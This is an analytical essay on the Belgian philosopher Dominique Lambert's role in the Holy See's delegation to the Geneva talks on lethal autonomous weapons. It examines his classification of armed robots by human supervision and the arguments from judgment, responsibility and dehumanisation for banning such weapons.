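# Dominique Lambert and the Holy See's case against autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

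## Who Lambert is and what the record shows of his role in Geneva

Dominique Lambert is a Belgian physicist and philosopher at the University of Namur who sat in the Holy See's delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2019. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, was among the first to call for a ban on these weapons, which diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. States have never agreed on a definition, but the term roughly covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Lambert also wrote the three reports that make up most of a 2017 volume, de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Two members of the Holy See's mission in Geneva wrote the volume's editorial, and the volume reprints four Holy See documents. His seat in the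 delegation and this volume are the direct evidence of his role. Two of the reprinted documents, which the mission issued in 2015 and 2016, name no author, and it is harder to establish whether Lambert helped write them.

Lambert was born in Namur in 1960 and studied at the Université catholique de Louvain, where he took doctorates in physics in 1988 and philosophy in 1996. At Namur he became a full professor in both the faculty of sciences and the faculty of letters, and he also teaches logic and the philosophy of nature at the diocesan seminary. Outside ethics he is best known for the first detailed biography of Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and cosmologist whose "primeval atom" was an early form of the big bang theory. The book came out in French in 2000 and in English in 2015. He has been a member of the Royal Academy of Belgium since 2005. His connections to the military and the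 Vatican are more relevant to his work on autonomous weapons. He is an associate researcher at the research centre of Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer school, and he has been a consultant to the Pontifical Council for Culture, the Vatican department that dealt with the arts and sciences. He came to the subject of armed robots as a philosopher of science, without a career in law or diplomacy.

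### The treaty under which the talks take place

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its main text sets out general rules, and the bans and limits on particular weapons are in protocols, which states accept separately. Protocol I forbids weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot find in the body. Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions left behind by war. Protocol IV, of 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Campaigners against LAWS like to cite it because states agreed on it before such lasers were used on the battlefield. A ban on LAWS within the CCW would most naturally take the form of a further protocol. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development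 of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), presented the treaty's review conference of November 2026 as the chance to start negotiating one.

The parties decide by consensus, so in practice one determined objector can stop a decision. This is a major reason the talks have been slow. In March 2026, twelve years after they began, 128 states were still discussing whether to agree on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations (Al-Monitor, 2026).

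For the first three years, the parties kept discussion of the subject separate from any decision about it. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, each about a week long. Under the mandate for the second meeting, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces, the chair was to write a report "under his or her own responsibility", so no state had to endorse its contents. The Arms Control Association's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reports that representatives of 88 countries attended, and that the Holy See was one of a small group, with Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan, that continued to call for a ban. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) records that the parties agreed to a third meeting in November 2015, during a debate that also covered incendiary weapons and mines.

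At the end of that third round, states recommended setting up a formal body, an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts. Stop Killer Robots' *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017) describes this as their first agreed recommendation on what to do next. The treaty's Fifth Review Conference created the group in 2016. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017 under an Indian chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, when the treaty had 125 parties, according to UN Geneva's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet* (2017). The group consists of national delegations rather than specialists chosen for their knowledge. A "governmental expert" is whoever a government decides to send, whether a diplomat, a colonel or a professor.

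### How an observer can be a party

The Holy See's office in Geneva is called a Permanent Observer Mission, and at the United Nations the Holy See is an observer without a vote in the General Assembly. In an interview reposted in World Interfaith Harmony Week's *Diplomacy of the conscience*, Archbishop Bernardito Auza, who represented the Holy See in New York, recalled that Pope John Paul II decided in 2004 against seeking full membership, mainly to remain neutral.

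A treaty has its own membership, however, and the Holy See is a full party to the CCW. It is a subject of international law in its own right, distinct from the territory of Vatican City, and can join treaties and some organisations as a full participant. Vatican City State's *Partecipation in International Organizations* lists it as an observer at the UN and a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) lists it among the High Contracting Parties at that year's sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts. Its consent therefore counts towards consensus like that of any other party, and it can submit working papers and propose wording on the same terms.

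The Holy See's annual register of its delegates to international meetings is inconsistent about their status at the CCW. The 2022 edition, *Le Saint-Siège et les Organisations internationales*, calls them simply "délégués", while it calls the group at the UN Human Rights Council a "délégation d'observation". The 2017 register uses "délégués d'observation" for the autonomous weapons meeting too. The UN's list is the better guide to legal standing, since the secretariat has to know who counts as a party. The observer label in 2017 probably just reflects the habits of an office that usually attends meetings as an observer.

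### Where Lambert's name appears

The 2017 register lists Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, "Prof. Dominique Lambert" and Diego Mauri as the Holy See's three delegates to the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts, the meeting at which the talks became formal. It does not list Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who headed the mission at the time, for that session, but it does list him that week at a copyright committee and at a meeting on refugees.

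Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) records that the Holy See spoke in the general exchange of views on the opening day, but identifies the speaker only as "Mr.", which fits all three delegates. The entry gives no reason to think the speaker was Lambert rather than Abi Ghanem, who worked for the mission and would have been the more obvious choice.

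The UN's participant list for 2019 has four people for the Holy See: Jurkovič as head of delegation, Mauro Cionini as counsellor, Lambert as "Professor, Permanent Mission, Geneva" and Stefano Saldi as attaché. The list covers two sessions, 25–29 March and 20–21 August. For some delegations, including Brazil's and Ireland's, it marks which session the head attended. The Holy See's entry has no such marks, so Lambert may have attended in March, August or both.

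The mission probably accredited Lambert as part of its team for the sessions, although his title on that list, "Permanent Mission, Geneva", could suggest that he was on its staff. Cionini and Saldi have diplomatic ranks, while Lambert has an academic one, and his chair was in Namur. Accrediting academics was ordinary practice. Japan's delegation in 2019 included a professor of international studies, whom the list enters under his own university, and the Vatican's registers list many professors whom it sent to UN committees in New York and Geneva.

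Lambert was not a delegate in 2022. The Holy See's register for that year lists the same four people at both sessions on autonomous weapons, in March and in July: Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, Monsignor John Putzer, Saldi and Domitilla Mazzoleni. Lambert may still have advised the mission from Namur by telephone or e-mail, which a register of delegates would not record.

| Sessions | Holy See delegates named | Lambert's title |
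|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Abi Ghanem, Lambert, Mauri | "Prof." |
| March and August 2019 | Jurkovič, Cionini, Lambert, Saldi | "Professor, Permanent Mission, Geneva" |
| March and July 2022 | Nwachukwu, Putzer, Saldi, Mazzoleni | not listed |

A participant list shows that a government accredited someone, but not what he said in the room, what he drafted beforehand or how much his colleagues listened to him. A seat in 2017 also cannot show who wrote a paper in 2015. At the informal meetings, academics could contribute without belonging to any delegation. UNODA's page of documents for the 2016 meeting has entries under the names of individual scholars, such as Eliav Lieblich of Herzliya and Didier Danet of Saint-Cyr, alongside one for the Holy See.

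### The 2017 volume

The book shows more about the working relationship than the lists do. It appeared in a series of working papers from the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body at Chambésy, just outside Geneva. Its editors were Alice de La Rochefoucauld, the foundation's director, and Saldi, the attaché who later served with Lambert in the 2019 delegation. The foundation and the mission were closely tied. The Holy See's register for 2017 lists de La Rochefoucauld as a delegate to three sessions of the Human Rights Council.

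Lambert's three reports form the first section. The longest, at about thirty pages, deals with LAWS and ethics and sorts robots by how far humans supervise them. Lambert wrote it with the Geneva debate in mind, and he tries to define more precisely the phrase "meaningful human control", then current at the CCW. The second report is about "augmented" soldiers, whose bodies or minds an army has altered to improve their performance. The third, only a few pages long, argues for an ethics that starts from responsible people who know their own limits. The University of Namur lists this third report as *The Need for an Ethics of the Responsible Person* (2017) and gives its original language as French. If that is right, the printed English is a translation, and its wording may be the translator's, which matters for any comparison with the mission's English papers.

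The second section, which de La Rochefoucauld introduces, contains the Holy See's documents. Two are speeches given at the informal meetings, by Archbishop Silvano Tomasi on 13 May 2014 and Archbishop Jurkovič on 11 April 2016. The other two are unsigned papers by the mission, *The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems – Ethical Questions* (16 April 2015) and *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (7 April 2016).

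The editors' decision to publish these texts in the same volume as Lambert's reports shows that they thought the documents belonged together, not that he wrote them all. The volume never credits him with the texts. Its contents page lists him as a professor at Namur and a member of the Royal Academy, and mentions no post at the mission. His own reports were issued as Caritas in Veritate Foundation reports and do not bind the Holy See.

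The 2017 editorial is the most direct evidence of Lambert's influence. Abi Ghanem and Saldi, who worked for the mission, signed it with that affiliation. They refer readers to the definition of LAWS in Lambert's first report and adopt his division of machines into controlled, supervised, autonomous and innovative. They conclude that one "must certainly consider" prohibiting research and development of innovative armed robots, those whose programming and learning no human supervises. But as an editorial, it did not have to be treated at the CCW as the Holy See's proposal. Its declared purpose was to provoke debate and help develop "an informed position", and it offers a set of questions as a possible ethical checklist for later discussions.

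### What a professor can decide in an archbishop's delegation

The Holy See speaks in Geneva through its permanent observer, an archbishop who answers to the Secretariat of State in Rome. Tomasi held the post at the first informal meeting and, as observer, warned of the "dehumanization of warfare" in the speech that Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) published. Jurkovič succeeded him, followed by Nwachukwu. An outside expert in such a delegation can supply definitions and arguments, comment on drafts, explain to the diplomats what a learning system does, and, if the head of his delegation allows it, answer technical questions from other delegations. He cannot accept or block a text on the Holy See's behalf or change its position on his own authority. The statement of November 2017 would have been the Holy See's even if Lambert had read it out himself.

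An idea of Lambert's could enter an official text only if someone at the mission wanted it there, and the text would not name him as its source. The staff, who stayed on when archbishops changed, were best placed to bring ideas into these texts. Abi Ghanem was already listed as an attaché of the mission in a United Nations (2015) list of delegates to a meeting on cluster munitions, and Saldi was still handling autonomous weapons in 2022, under a different archbishop.

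At least one sentence seems to have carried over from the editorial by Abi Ghanem and Saldi to the Holy See's statements in Geneva. The editorial closes with a warning about a world that leaves autonomous machines to manage, "rigidly or randomly", fundamental questions of human life. On 9 April 2018 Jurkovič said almost the same thing to the Group of Governmental Experts, with "systems" in place of "machines", as quoted in Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018). The match is so close that it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the two mission officials signed the editorial, and we can't tell from the sentence alone whether they got it from Lambert.

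## Which weapons the ban is meant to cover

Between 2015 and 2017, the Holy See's mission and Lambert gave three different descriptions of the weapons that states should ban. In its 2015 paper, the mission proposed banning lethal weapons that might escape human control. In 2016, it listed the conditions for human control of a robot. In 2017, Lambert, writing under his own name, sorted robots according to whether humans supervise their programming and their learning. The descriptions agree about the most extreme machines but disagree about weapons similar to some that armies already have.

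### Control as the test

In its April 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, the mission proposed to prohibit weapons that have lethal capacity and could escape effective human control. The ban would cover even an automatic or partly autonomous weapon if its operators could lose control of it. The mission defined an autonomous weapon as an armed system that can innovate by adopting behaviour that the responsible user has not foreseen and prescribed. Such a weapon can by definition escape control, so the ban would always cover it.

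The mission never said how likely the "possible" loss of control in this wording had to be. In the same paper, it conceded that no software, however sophisticated, can be absolutely guaranteed not to do what its user has forbidden, because of the logical limits of algorithms as well as bugs, viruses and hacking. Taken literally, the two statements together would ban every lethal weapon that runs on software, which the mission can hardly have intended. Archbishop Tomasi's speech to the experts' meeting on the same day was easier to apply. According to Vatican Radio's (2015) summary, he thought it wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans "cannot" effectively control, which suggests an actual lack of control and not just the chance of losing it.

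A year later the mission broke control down into things that a state could check. Under the 2016 paper, human control of a robot is "significant" (probably a translation of the French for "meaningful") if three conditions hold together:

- a human supervises the robot and can switch off its autonomous mode at any time;
- the users know all of its possible behaviours;
- they also know its environment, meaning the boundaries of the area, the people and property inside it, and the events likely to happen there.

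The mission also applied these conditions to unarmed machines, giving the example of a repair robot in a nuclear power plant. The perimeter is well marked, but if the robot can reprogram itself, nobody can predict what it might do there.

The mission was less clear about what follows when a condition is not met. It wrote that an armed robot without supervision, or in an open environment, is "likely to pose serious problems" of law or ethics, which is weaker than calling for a ban. But it began the paper by defining autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and act on a target without human supervision, and ended by asking the CCW to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that did these things unsupervised could therefore meet the definition, whatever its users knew about its behaviour or surroundings.

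### Lambert's classification of 2017

In *The Humanization of Robots*, Lambert first distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine works without supervision, but its makers know exactly what it will do because they planned its response to each stimulus. An autonomous machine is always somewhat unpredictable. Lambert compares one kind of autonomous machine to a coin, which will land heads or tails, though nobody knows which. Programmers can fix everything such a machine may do, and know how probable each action is, without knowing which action it will take in a situation they did not foresee. With an innovative machine, they do not even know all the possible actions. The mission's 2016 paper makes the same distinction. It accepts an unarmed robot whose next action is unpredictable, provided that its users know all its possible actions and its surroundings.

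A machine can become innovative by rewriting its own code or by learning without supervision. Lambert's example of rewriting is genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a program and keep the versions that do best at a task. Learning does not make a machine innovative if a human tutor chooses the data and directs the process.

People who write about military robots usually describe human control by saying where the human stands in relation to a "loop". A human in the loop pilots the machine, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. Lambert's objection is that this covers only piloting and the supervision of piloting. It leaves out programming and learning, which humans may or may not supervise wherever they stand. His own table has a row for each position, with "Yes/No" wherever both are possible. Written out in full, it gives five types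 of robot:

| Human's position | Pilots the machine | Supervises the piloting | Supervises programming and learning | Lambert's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes | Both | Controlled |
| On the loop | No | Yes | Both | Strongly supervised |
| On the loop | No | Yes | One or neither | Weakly supervised, innovative |
| Out of the loop | No | No | Both | Weakly autonomous |
| Out of the loop | No | No | One or neither | Strongly autonomous, innovative |

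Most military drones of 2017 belonged in the top row because a pilot flew them remotely. The adjectives are easy to misread because strong supervision is the safest arrangement short of piloting, while strong autonomy is the most dangerous. Innovation and autonomy are separate properties. A weakly supervised robot is innovative even though someone can stop it, and a weakly autonomous robot is not innovative even though nobody is watching it.

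Lambert uses these terms to try to set strong supervision as the minimum for "meaningful human control." He then concludes that states should "in all cases" prohibit the development of innovative armed robots, including those that a human watches. He defends including watched robots by comparing them to soldiers, arguing that a commander who sends out badly trained troops acts irresponsibly even if he watches them.

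The mission's officials defined the scope of the ban slightly differently. In their editorial to the volume, Abi Ghanem and Saldi describe the innovative robots to be banned as those with no human supervision of programming, piloting or learning, which excludes supervised ones. De La Rochefoucauld, in her introduction to the Holy See's documents, writes that the mission was working for a treaty banning LAWS "as defined in the first part of this publication". That part consists of Lambert's reports, which give a broader definition of LAWS before discussing innovative machines, so her reference does not establish which weapons the treaty would cover.

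### The American definition

He takes the core of that broader definition from the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which he cites. The directive, revised in 2023, now defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had kept the 2012 definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". The 2023 text expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but no new definition appears to have followed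 by early December.

The American definition depends on whether a person or the machine picks the target, not on how the machine got its software. The Israeli Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, is therefore arguably autonomous, as Just Security points out, although it is nothing like Lambert's innovative machine. The Pentagon can use such a broad category because the category determines which weapons need senior officials' approval and does not forbid them. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stressed that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials often cite such a requirement. A treaty that banned everything in the American category would cover weapons that armies have had for thirty years, which gives Lambert a good practical reason to look for a narrower definition.

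Lambert's scope is in one respect wider than that of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which he used in its 2012 version. He counts "bots", programs that act inside computer networks, among the robots that can serve as weapons, while the 2012 document excludes systems for operations in cyberspace.

### A munition that nobody watches

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose engineers trained its target recognition on images they chose, tested it, and froze it before launch, so that it learns nothing in flight. A commander sends the munition over open country with farms and villages, and nobody watches it or can call it back. Such a weapon is plausible. Just Security describes the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly choose and attack targets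 without an operator, even where radio control is impossible.

The ban as worded in 2015 probably covers the munition, because its users lose control of it at launch and the mission wanted anything lethal to stay under "absolute human supervision". But this can be disputed, because the mission also described the danger as a weapon going beyond the limits set by its users on its own initiative. This munition never changes its orders. If it stays in its area and attacks only what it identifies as a tank, it has arguably kept to its limits, even if it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

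The 2016 conditions leave much less doubt that the munition's users lack significant control. Nobody supervises it or knows who or what is in the area. It may meet the condition on behaviour, since it can only fly, search, attack or give up, but all the conditions must be met. The munition also fits the mission's definition of an autonomous weapon.

On Lambert's classification, the same munition seems to be only weakly autonomous. Humans supervised its programming and learning, so it is not innovative and escapes the one prohibition he applies "in all cases". He would still object to it, because he calls the absence of any supervision over a lethal system "extremely problematic", and the munition lacks the strong supervision he requires for meaningful control. His last paragraph also says that LAWS in general contradict the rule that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects. But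 a treaty based on his explicit prohibition would not cover this weapon. The munition may not even count as a robot in his sense, because he assumes that users can recover a physical robot after it acts, and excludes cruise missiles for that reason. He probably did not have loitering munitions in mind, but a treaty would have to deal with that exclusion.

The gap exists because Lambert changed the criterion from how people use a weapon to how they make it. Under the 2016 conditions, it matters where the munition goes. Over a stretch of sea containing only one warship, it could at least satisfy the condition about the environment. Lambert still mentions geographical limits in 2017 as a form of indirect supervision, but they no longer affect a robot's class. A ban on innovative robots alone would therefore leave the existing law of war as the only check on sending a frozen, unwatched weapon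 over a village.

The frozen munition also exposes a weakness in Lambert's definition of an innovative machine as one whose programming or learning nobody supervised. He objects to such machines because humans no longer know, even statistically, what they may do. With trained image recognition, humans can lack that knowledge even when they supervised everything. The engineers know how often their munition errs on pictures like those in their tests, but not how often it will err over a snowbound village unlike anything in those pictures. Like a coin, it still has only two possible outcomes, attacking or holding back, but nobody knows the odds, whereas the programmers in Lambert's comparison did. If his real objection is to ignorance of what a machine may do, he needs to put the environment back into the definition.

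### The supervisor who is too late

Lambert points out that a supervised robot acts first and the human reacts. In critical situations, which he thinks are frequent, the operator may have time only to observe the damage. In Abi Ghanem's English translation, Lambert calls such supervision a "lure"; the French word was probably *leurre*, a decoy or an illusion. He concludes that the operator is then out of the loop in practice, and that states should accept supervised armed robots only with great caution.

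Lambert's table counts a robot as supervised if a human has the opportunity to intervene, but it does not specify how much time the human must have. Suppose that an automatic gun gives its operator half a second to stop it. If humans wrote its program and supervised its learning, the table classifies it as strongly supervised, although in practice it is weakly autonomous. Either way, it falls outside the ban on innovative robots. Lambert says that meaningful control requires "at least" strong supervision, which leaves room for a further condition about time, but he never states one.

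The mission's 2016 condition has the same flaw, because a switch that works at any time is useless to someone who notices the target only after the shot. The vaguer 2015 term, "effective control", handles the case better, since control that comes too late is not effective. The Pentagon avoids the difficulty by classing a weapon as autonomous whether or not an operator can override it. In 2012 it also required designers to make weapons that finish an attack within a time consistent with their commanders' and operators' intentions, break it off, or ask for human input. That rule at least addresses time, but it does not guarantee the operator enough time to think.

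### Defence against a swarm

Some of the strongest military arguments for autonomous weapons also come from the shortage of time. In a saturating attack, an enemy sends so many drones or missiles at once that human defenders cannot respond to them all. In 2017 Lambert treated this mainly as an obstacle to agreement, because he thought governments would readily give up weapons that might turn on their owners but be much more reluctant to give up weapons presented as an answer to a swarm. He replied that stockpiling such weapons as a deterrent would start an arms race like the nuclear one, and that they might reach irresponsible armed groups. He did not say whether a state under attack could use an autonomous defence, but his definition of armed robots covered both offensive and defensive operations.

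Lambert returned to the question in 2022 in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, a paper for the research centre at Saint-Cyr. He describes a dilemma: a country that renounces autonomous weapons may be defenceless against them, but a country that adopts them may lose control of its own. He looks first to diplomacy, and sets out three minimum requirements. States should create international legal instruments for reviewing plans for highly autonomous weapons, in the spirit of Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. They should cooperate on intelligence, using AI heavily to detect threats early, perhaps on the model of the organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test ban. And they should develop defences that respect humanitarian law and preserve meaningful human control.

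The third requirement contains the main change. Lambert now calls it legitimate to prepare purely defensive robotic systems that protect people and installations, and he accepts that they will need "large degrees of freedom" to be fast enough. The authorities may be linked to the machine directly or through a carefully studied division of work, so he does not seem to require a human to approve each shot, a question he had left open in 2017. His limit on innovation has not changed. Constraints based on military and political intentions must bound what the system can do, and nobody may leave its behaviour to the machine's "pure inventiveness". In the terms of 2017, he would allow strongly supervised defences and probably weakly autonomous ones. He was writing for an army this time, which may explain some of the difference in emphasis.

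American policy had allowed for this case ten years earlier, with tighter conditions. A 2012 Department of Defense directive let human-supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed installations and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" without special approval from senior officials, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. Breaking Defense reported that a 2023 revision extended the exemption to some systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment. Lambert's paper does not explicitly set either limit. He requires respect for civilians and proportionate force, but he does not restrict defensive robots to shooting at other machines. That restriction would be the simplest way to keep them from killing people by mistake, though a piloted aircraft would still be a hard case.

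His permission is also hard to reconcile with his own account of swarms. In the same paper, he warns that when many machines react to one another, whether they are defending or attacking, they can produce collective behaviour that nobody foresaw, and feedback between them can turn a small disturbance into a disaster. Engineers could therefore fix the possible actions of every drone in a defensive swarm and still not know what the swarm would do. Lambert asks for legal mechanisms to prevent the development of weapons that could escape human control because they are complex or unstable, which is close to the mission's 2015 formula. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a large defensive swarm would pass that test.

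## The arguments for prohibition and the objections to them

Lambert bases his case for prohibition on a principle he calls anthropological coherence, or non-contradiction. In his longest report for de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, he writes that any technology must be compatible with our conception of the human person. It would be contradictory to build a machine to serve people if it also diminished them in body, mind or relationships. He conceives of a person as someone who acts consciously, answers for those acts, lives with others as brothers and sisters, and can feel compassion and forgive. Machine autonomy does not always conflict with this conception, and he welcomes a system that takes over an aircraft when the pilot collapses, and robots that explore places in space where people cannot go.

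People can accept part of Lambert's principle whatever their philosophy. Anyone who builds a tool for a purpose has a reason to reject one that defeats that purpose. A general, for example, does not want a weapon that attacks his own troops. But this part only supports a demand for reliable weapons. The rest depends on what counts as diminishing a person, and people disagree about that. Someone who thinks our main duty in war is to kill as few people as possible could accept the whole principle and conclude that armies should use autonomous weapons whenever they are more accurate.

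It is also unclear whom the principle protects. Armies build weapons to destroy human bodies, so if the principle protected everyone a technology affects, it would forbid rifles. Lambert accepts legitimate defence, so he must be thinking mainly of the people who use the weapon. On this reading, autonomous weapons are incoherent because they take decisions away from their users and hide the users' responsibility. This reading is easier to defend, but it leaves out the people the weapon kills, who presumably have the stronger complaint.

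Lambert knows that states with different cultures will not agree on a philosophy, so he offers a ten-point checklist of questions that he thinks every state should consider. The points cover a robot's predictability, its users' freedom, individuality, dignity, bodily limits, privacy, the effects on civilians, human relationships, the limits of algorithms, and responsibility. A defence ministry of any persuasion could answer some of the questions, such as whether the robot stays in the zone that the authorities prescribed. Other questions assume claims that Lambert needs to prove. For example, he asks whether "we" are aware that nobody can completely reduce prudent judgment to an algorithm, and someone who thinks it possible can only reject the question. No answer to any of the questions leads automatically to a ban, so Lambert needs further arguments for one. A state could go through all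 ten points and keep its weapon, which makes the checklist more like the legal reviews of new weapons that he recommended in 2022 than like a prohibition.

### Judgment

The first argument concerns proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Applying proportionality means weighing things that nobody can properly put into numbers.
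2. Weighing them well sometimes means breaking the letter of a rule to save its spirit.
3. A machine can only follow rules, including rules for changing its rules.
4. A machine therefore cannot apply proportionality, and nobody should leave the task to one.

The mission stated the first premise in 2016, when it argued that a machine able to tell combatants from civilians would still fail at proportionality. The second premise comes from what Aristotle and Aquinas called prudence, the ability to apply general rules well to particular cases. Lambert gives the example of a fighter who is surrendering but still holds a gun, pointed at nobody. In *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire* (2019), de Boisboissel, a research engineer at Saint-Cyr, adds a child who aims a toy gun at a soldier. A programmer could write an exception for each case, but another would arise. De Boisboissel quotes Lambert's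 view that people must sometimes be able to leave every existing set of rules without "rules for leaving rules".

Lambert makes a related argument against software that is supposed to make weapons ethical. He thinks utilitarianism is the only ethic programmers could really implement, because it consists of a calculation. Someone would still have to decide how much a life counts and how much risk is acceptable, because the program cannot.

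An obvious objection is that trained systems do not work from rules that anyone wrote down. Engineers who want a neural network to recognise surrender show it thousands of examples, and it may then correctly classify cases that no rule-writer thought of. Lambert does discuss learning, asking where the machine should learn, for how long and from whose moral judgments, and how its teacher would rank principles such as doing good and doing no harm. These are good questions, but we could also ask them about the training of officers, and they don't show that the machine is confined to rules in the sense the argument requires. A network follows rules when it multiplies numbers. A brain may also follow physical laws when its neurons fire, but we don't conclude from this that officers lack judgment. The third premise is true of the machine's arithmetic, but the conclusion follows only if it is true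 of the machine's decisions.

Lambert would reply that breaking a rule for the sake of its spirit requires understanding what the rule means and what it is for, and he thinks programs lack this capacity. He draws on Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican who wrote about thinking machines in 1950, for the idea that machines innovate only by rules that people gave them, while people can step outside any framework. The original proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make it very hard to maintain that a machine built on rules cannot truly invent. But they don't show that a machine can tell when to set a rule aside for the sake of its purpose, because a proof succeeds by obeying the rules of logic, and anyone can check whether it does.

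A second objection is that even if machines understand nothing, this may not matter. If a system held its fire as wisely as careful officers did in thousands of varied exercises, the people in the village below would be just as safe. Lambert answers that a machine that passed every test would still only imitate a human being, and he returned to the danger of confusing humans with high-performance algorithms in *Ethique et autonomie* (2019). He may be right about imitation, but the law protects villagers from disproportionate attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a French philosopher who sat in France's delegation at the three informal meetings in Geneva, points out that humans break the law too, as war crimes show. He wants robots to respect it at least as well as humans would in the same circumstances.

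Lambert could give a better reply by pointing to cases like the frozen munition over a snowbound village, where test results are a poor guide. Such cases are a strong reason to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians today, but that reason weakens as tests improve, and it hardly applies to a stretch of ocean with no civilians. The argument supports a general and permanent ban only if machines could never judge well, which Lambert has not established.

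### Responsibility

Lambert agrees with Kant that only free beings, not things, can be responsible. Handing a task to a robot therefore does not transfer any responsibility to it. The responsibility stays with the human who deploys the robot, just as a man who hires a killer remains guilty of the murder. Lambert worries that the human can hide this responsibility. After an attack kills civilians, a commander can blame a technical failure, and his lawyers can ask for one expert report after another until the trial stalls. A commander who expects to escape blame this way may take less care, or may choose a robot for this reason.

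Archbishop Tomasi made a stronger claim in the Holy See's 2014 statement, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. He warned of an "accountability vacuum" that would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for what an autonomous weapon did. Better investigations would not fill such a vacuum, because there would be nobody to find. But if Lambert is right that there is a culprit, states could make him easier to find by requiring a named officer to authorise each launch, fitting the weapon with a recorder and refusing to accept malfunction as an excuse. A system of regulation could meet Lambert's own demands. He asks for "traceability" and strict identification of those responsible. In 2022 he added a principle that he calls the permanent preservation of the meaning of actions, under which a robot must strictly carry out the intentions of the authorities who deployed it,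 partly so that they can always answer for what it does.

Jeangène Vilmer objects that autonomy complicates assigning responsibility but doesn't make it impossible. The manufacturer, the buyer and the user may share it, and a similar question arises with accidents that happen on autopilot. I think this comparison is too optimistic for war, where the state under suspicion often holds the data and its enemy may hold the wreckage. Lambert's point about incentives therefore holds even if the law is perfectly clear about who is responsible. But it also applies to guided missiles, which can malfunction too and give their users the same excuse.

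The accountability argument is stronger against machines that can produce new behaviour. Their commander could honestly say that nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did, which looks much like the accountability vacuum Tomasi described. Lambert's comparison with badly trained troops places the fault earlier, at the moment of deployment. If deploying such a weapon is always reckless, states have a good reason to forbid it outright rather than wait to prosecute the results. For weapons with known behaviour, the argument supports keeping records and making liability clear.

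Lambert opposes giving robots legal personality for the same reason. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended studying whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. Lambert thinks this would give the excuse legal force, because a compensation fund would pay the victims while the people who made the decision remained hidden.

### Dehumanisation

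Lambert's third argument starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's view that ethics begins when we meet the face of another person. That meeting can interrupt violence, including violence that comes from indifference rather than a wish to kill. Lambert compares a well-trained soldier to a fuse that cuts off the current of violence. He also draws on another French philosopher, Paul Ricoeur, who described forgiveness as a gift that goes beyond what justice requires. No rule about what people owe each other could produce forgiveness, so Lambert thinks no programmer could either. If lasting peace needs compassion and forgiveness, and these need human beings on the spot, then an army that replaces its soldiers with robots removes something that could have limited the war and helped to end it.

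Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose 2009 book Lambert cites, argued that a properly programmed robot would not take revenge on civilians, as soldiers sometimes do, because it would feel neither fear nor anger. Jeangène Vilmer's earlier article *Robots létaux autonomes* gives the example of Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 civilians in November 2005 in revenge for an attack on their convoy. He adds that a robot's lack of emotion could also be a drawback, since moral judgment may need emotions. De Boisboissel is sceptical about artificial conscience but accepts that a machine free of stress, anger, fear and vengefulness could follow the law better than a soldier, if someone could turn the law into algorithms.

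Lambert concedes that Arkin may be right in some cases. He replies that robots can malfunction or give too much weight to military usefulness, that moral education can prevent atrocities even in critical situations, and that the wish for robots shows a loss of confidence in human beings. The last reply is about the motives of people who want robots and gives no reason to expect the robots to behave worse than soldiers. The reply about education is more relevant, but Lambert gives no evidence that education would prevent as many killings as Arkin's robots might. To settle the matter, we would have to know how often soldiers' feelings save people and how often they get people killed.

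Soldiers can refuse orders, a point in favor of Lambert's side that this comparison misses. De Boisboissel notes that a French soldier must refuse orders contrary to the laws of war. A government that wanted a massacre would probably have less trouble using robots, because the limits on their actions would depend on whoever controlled their software.

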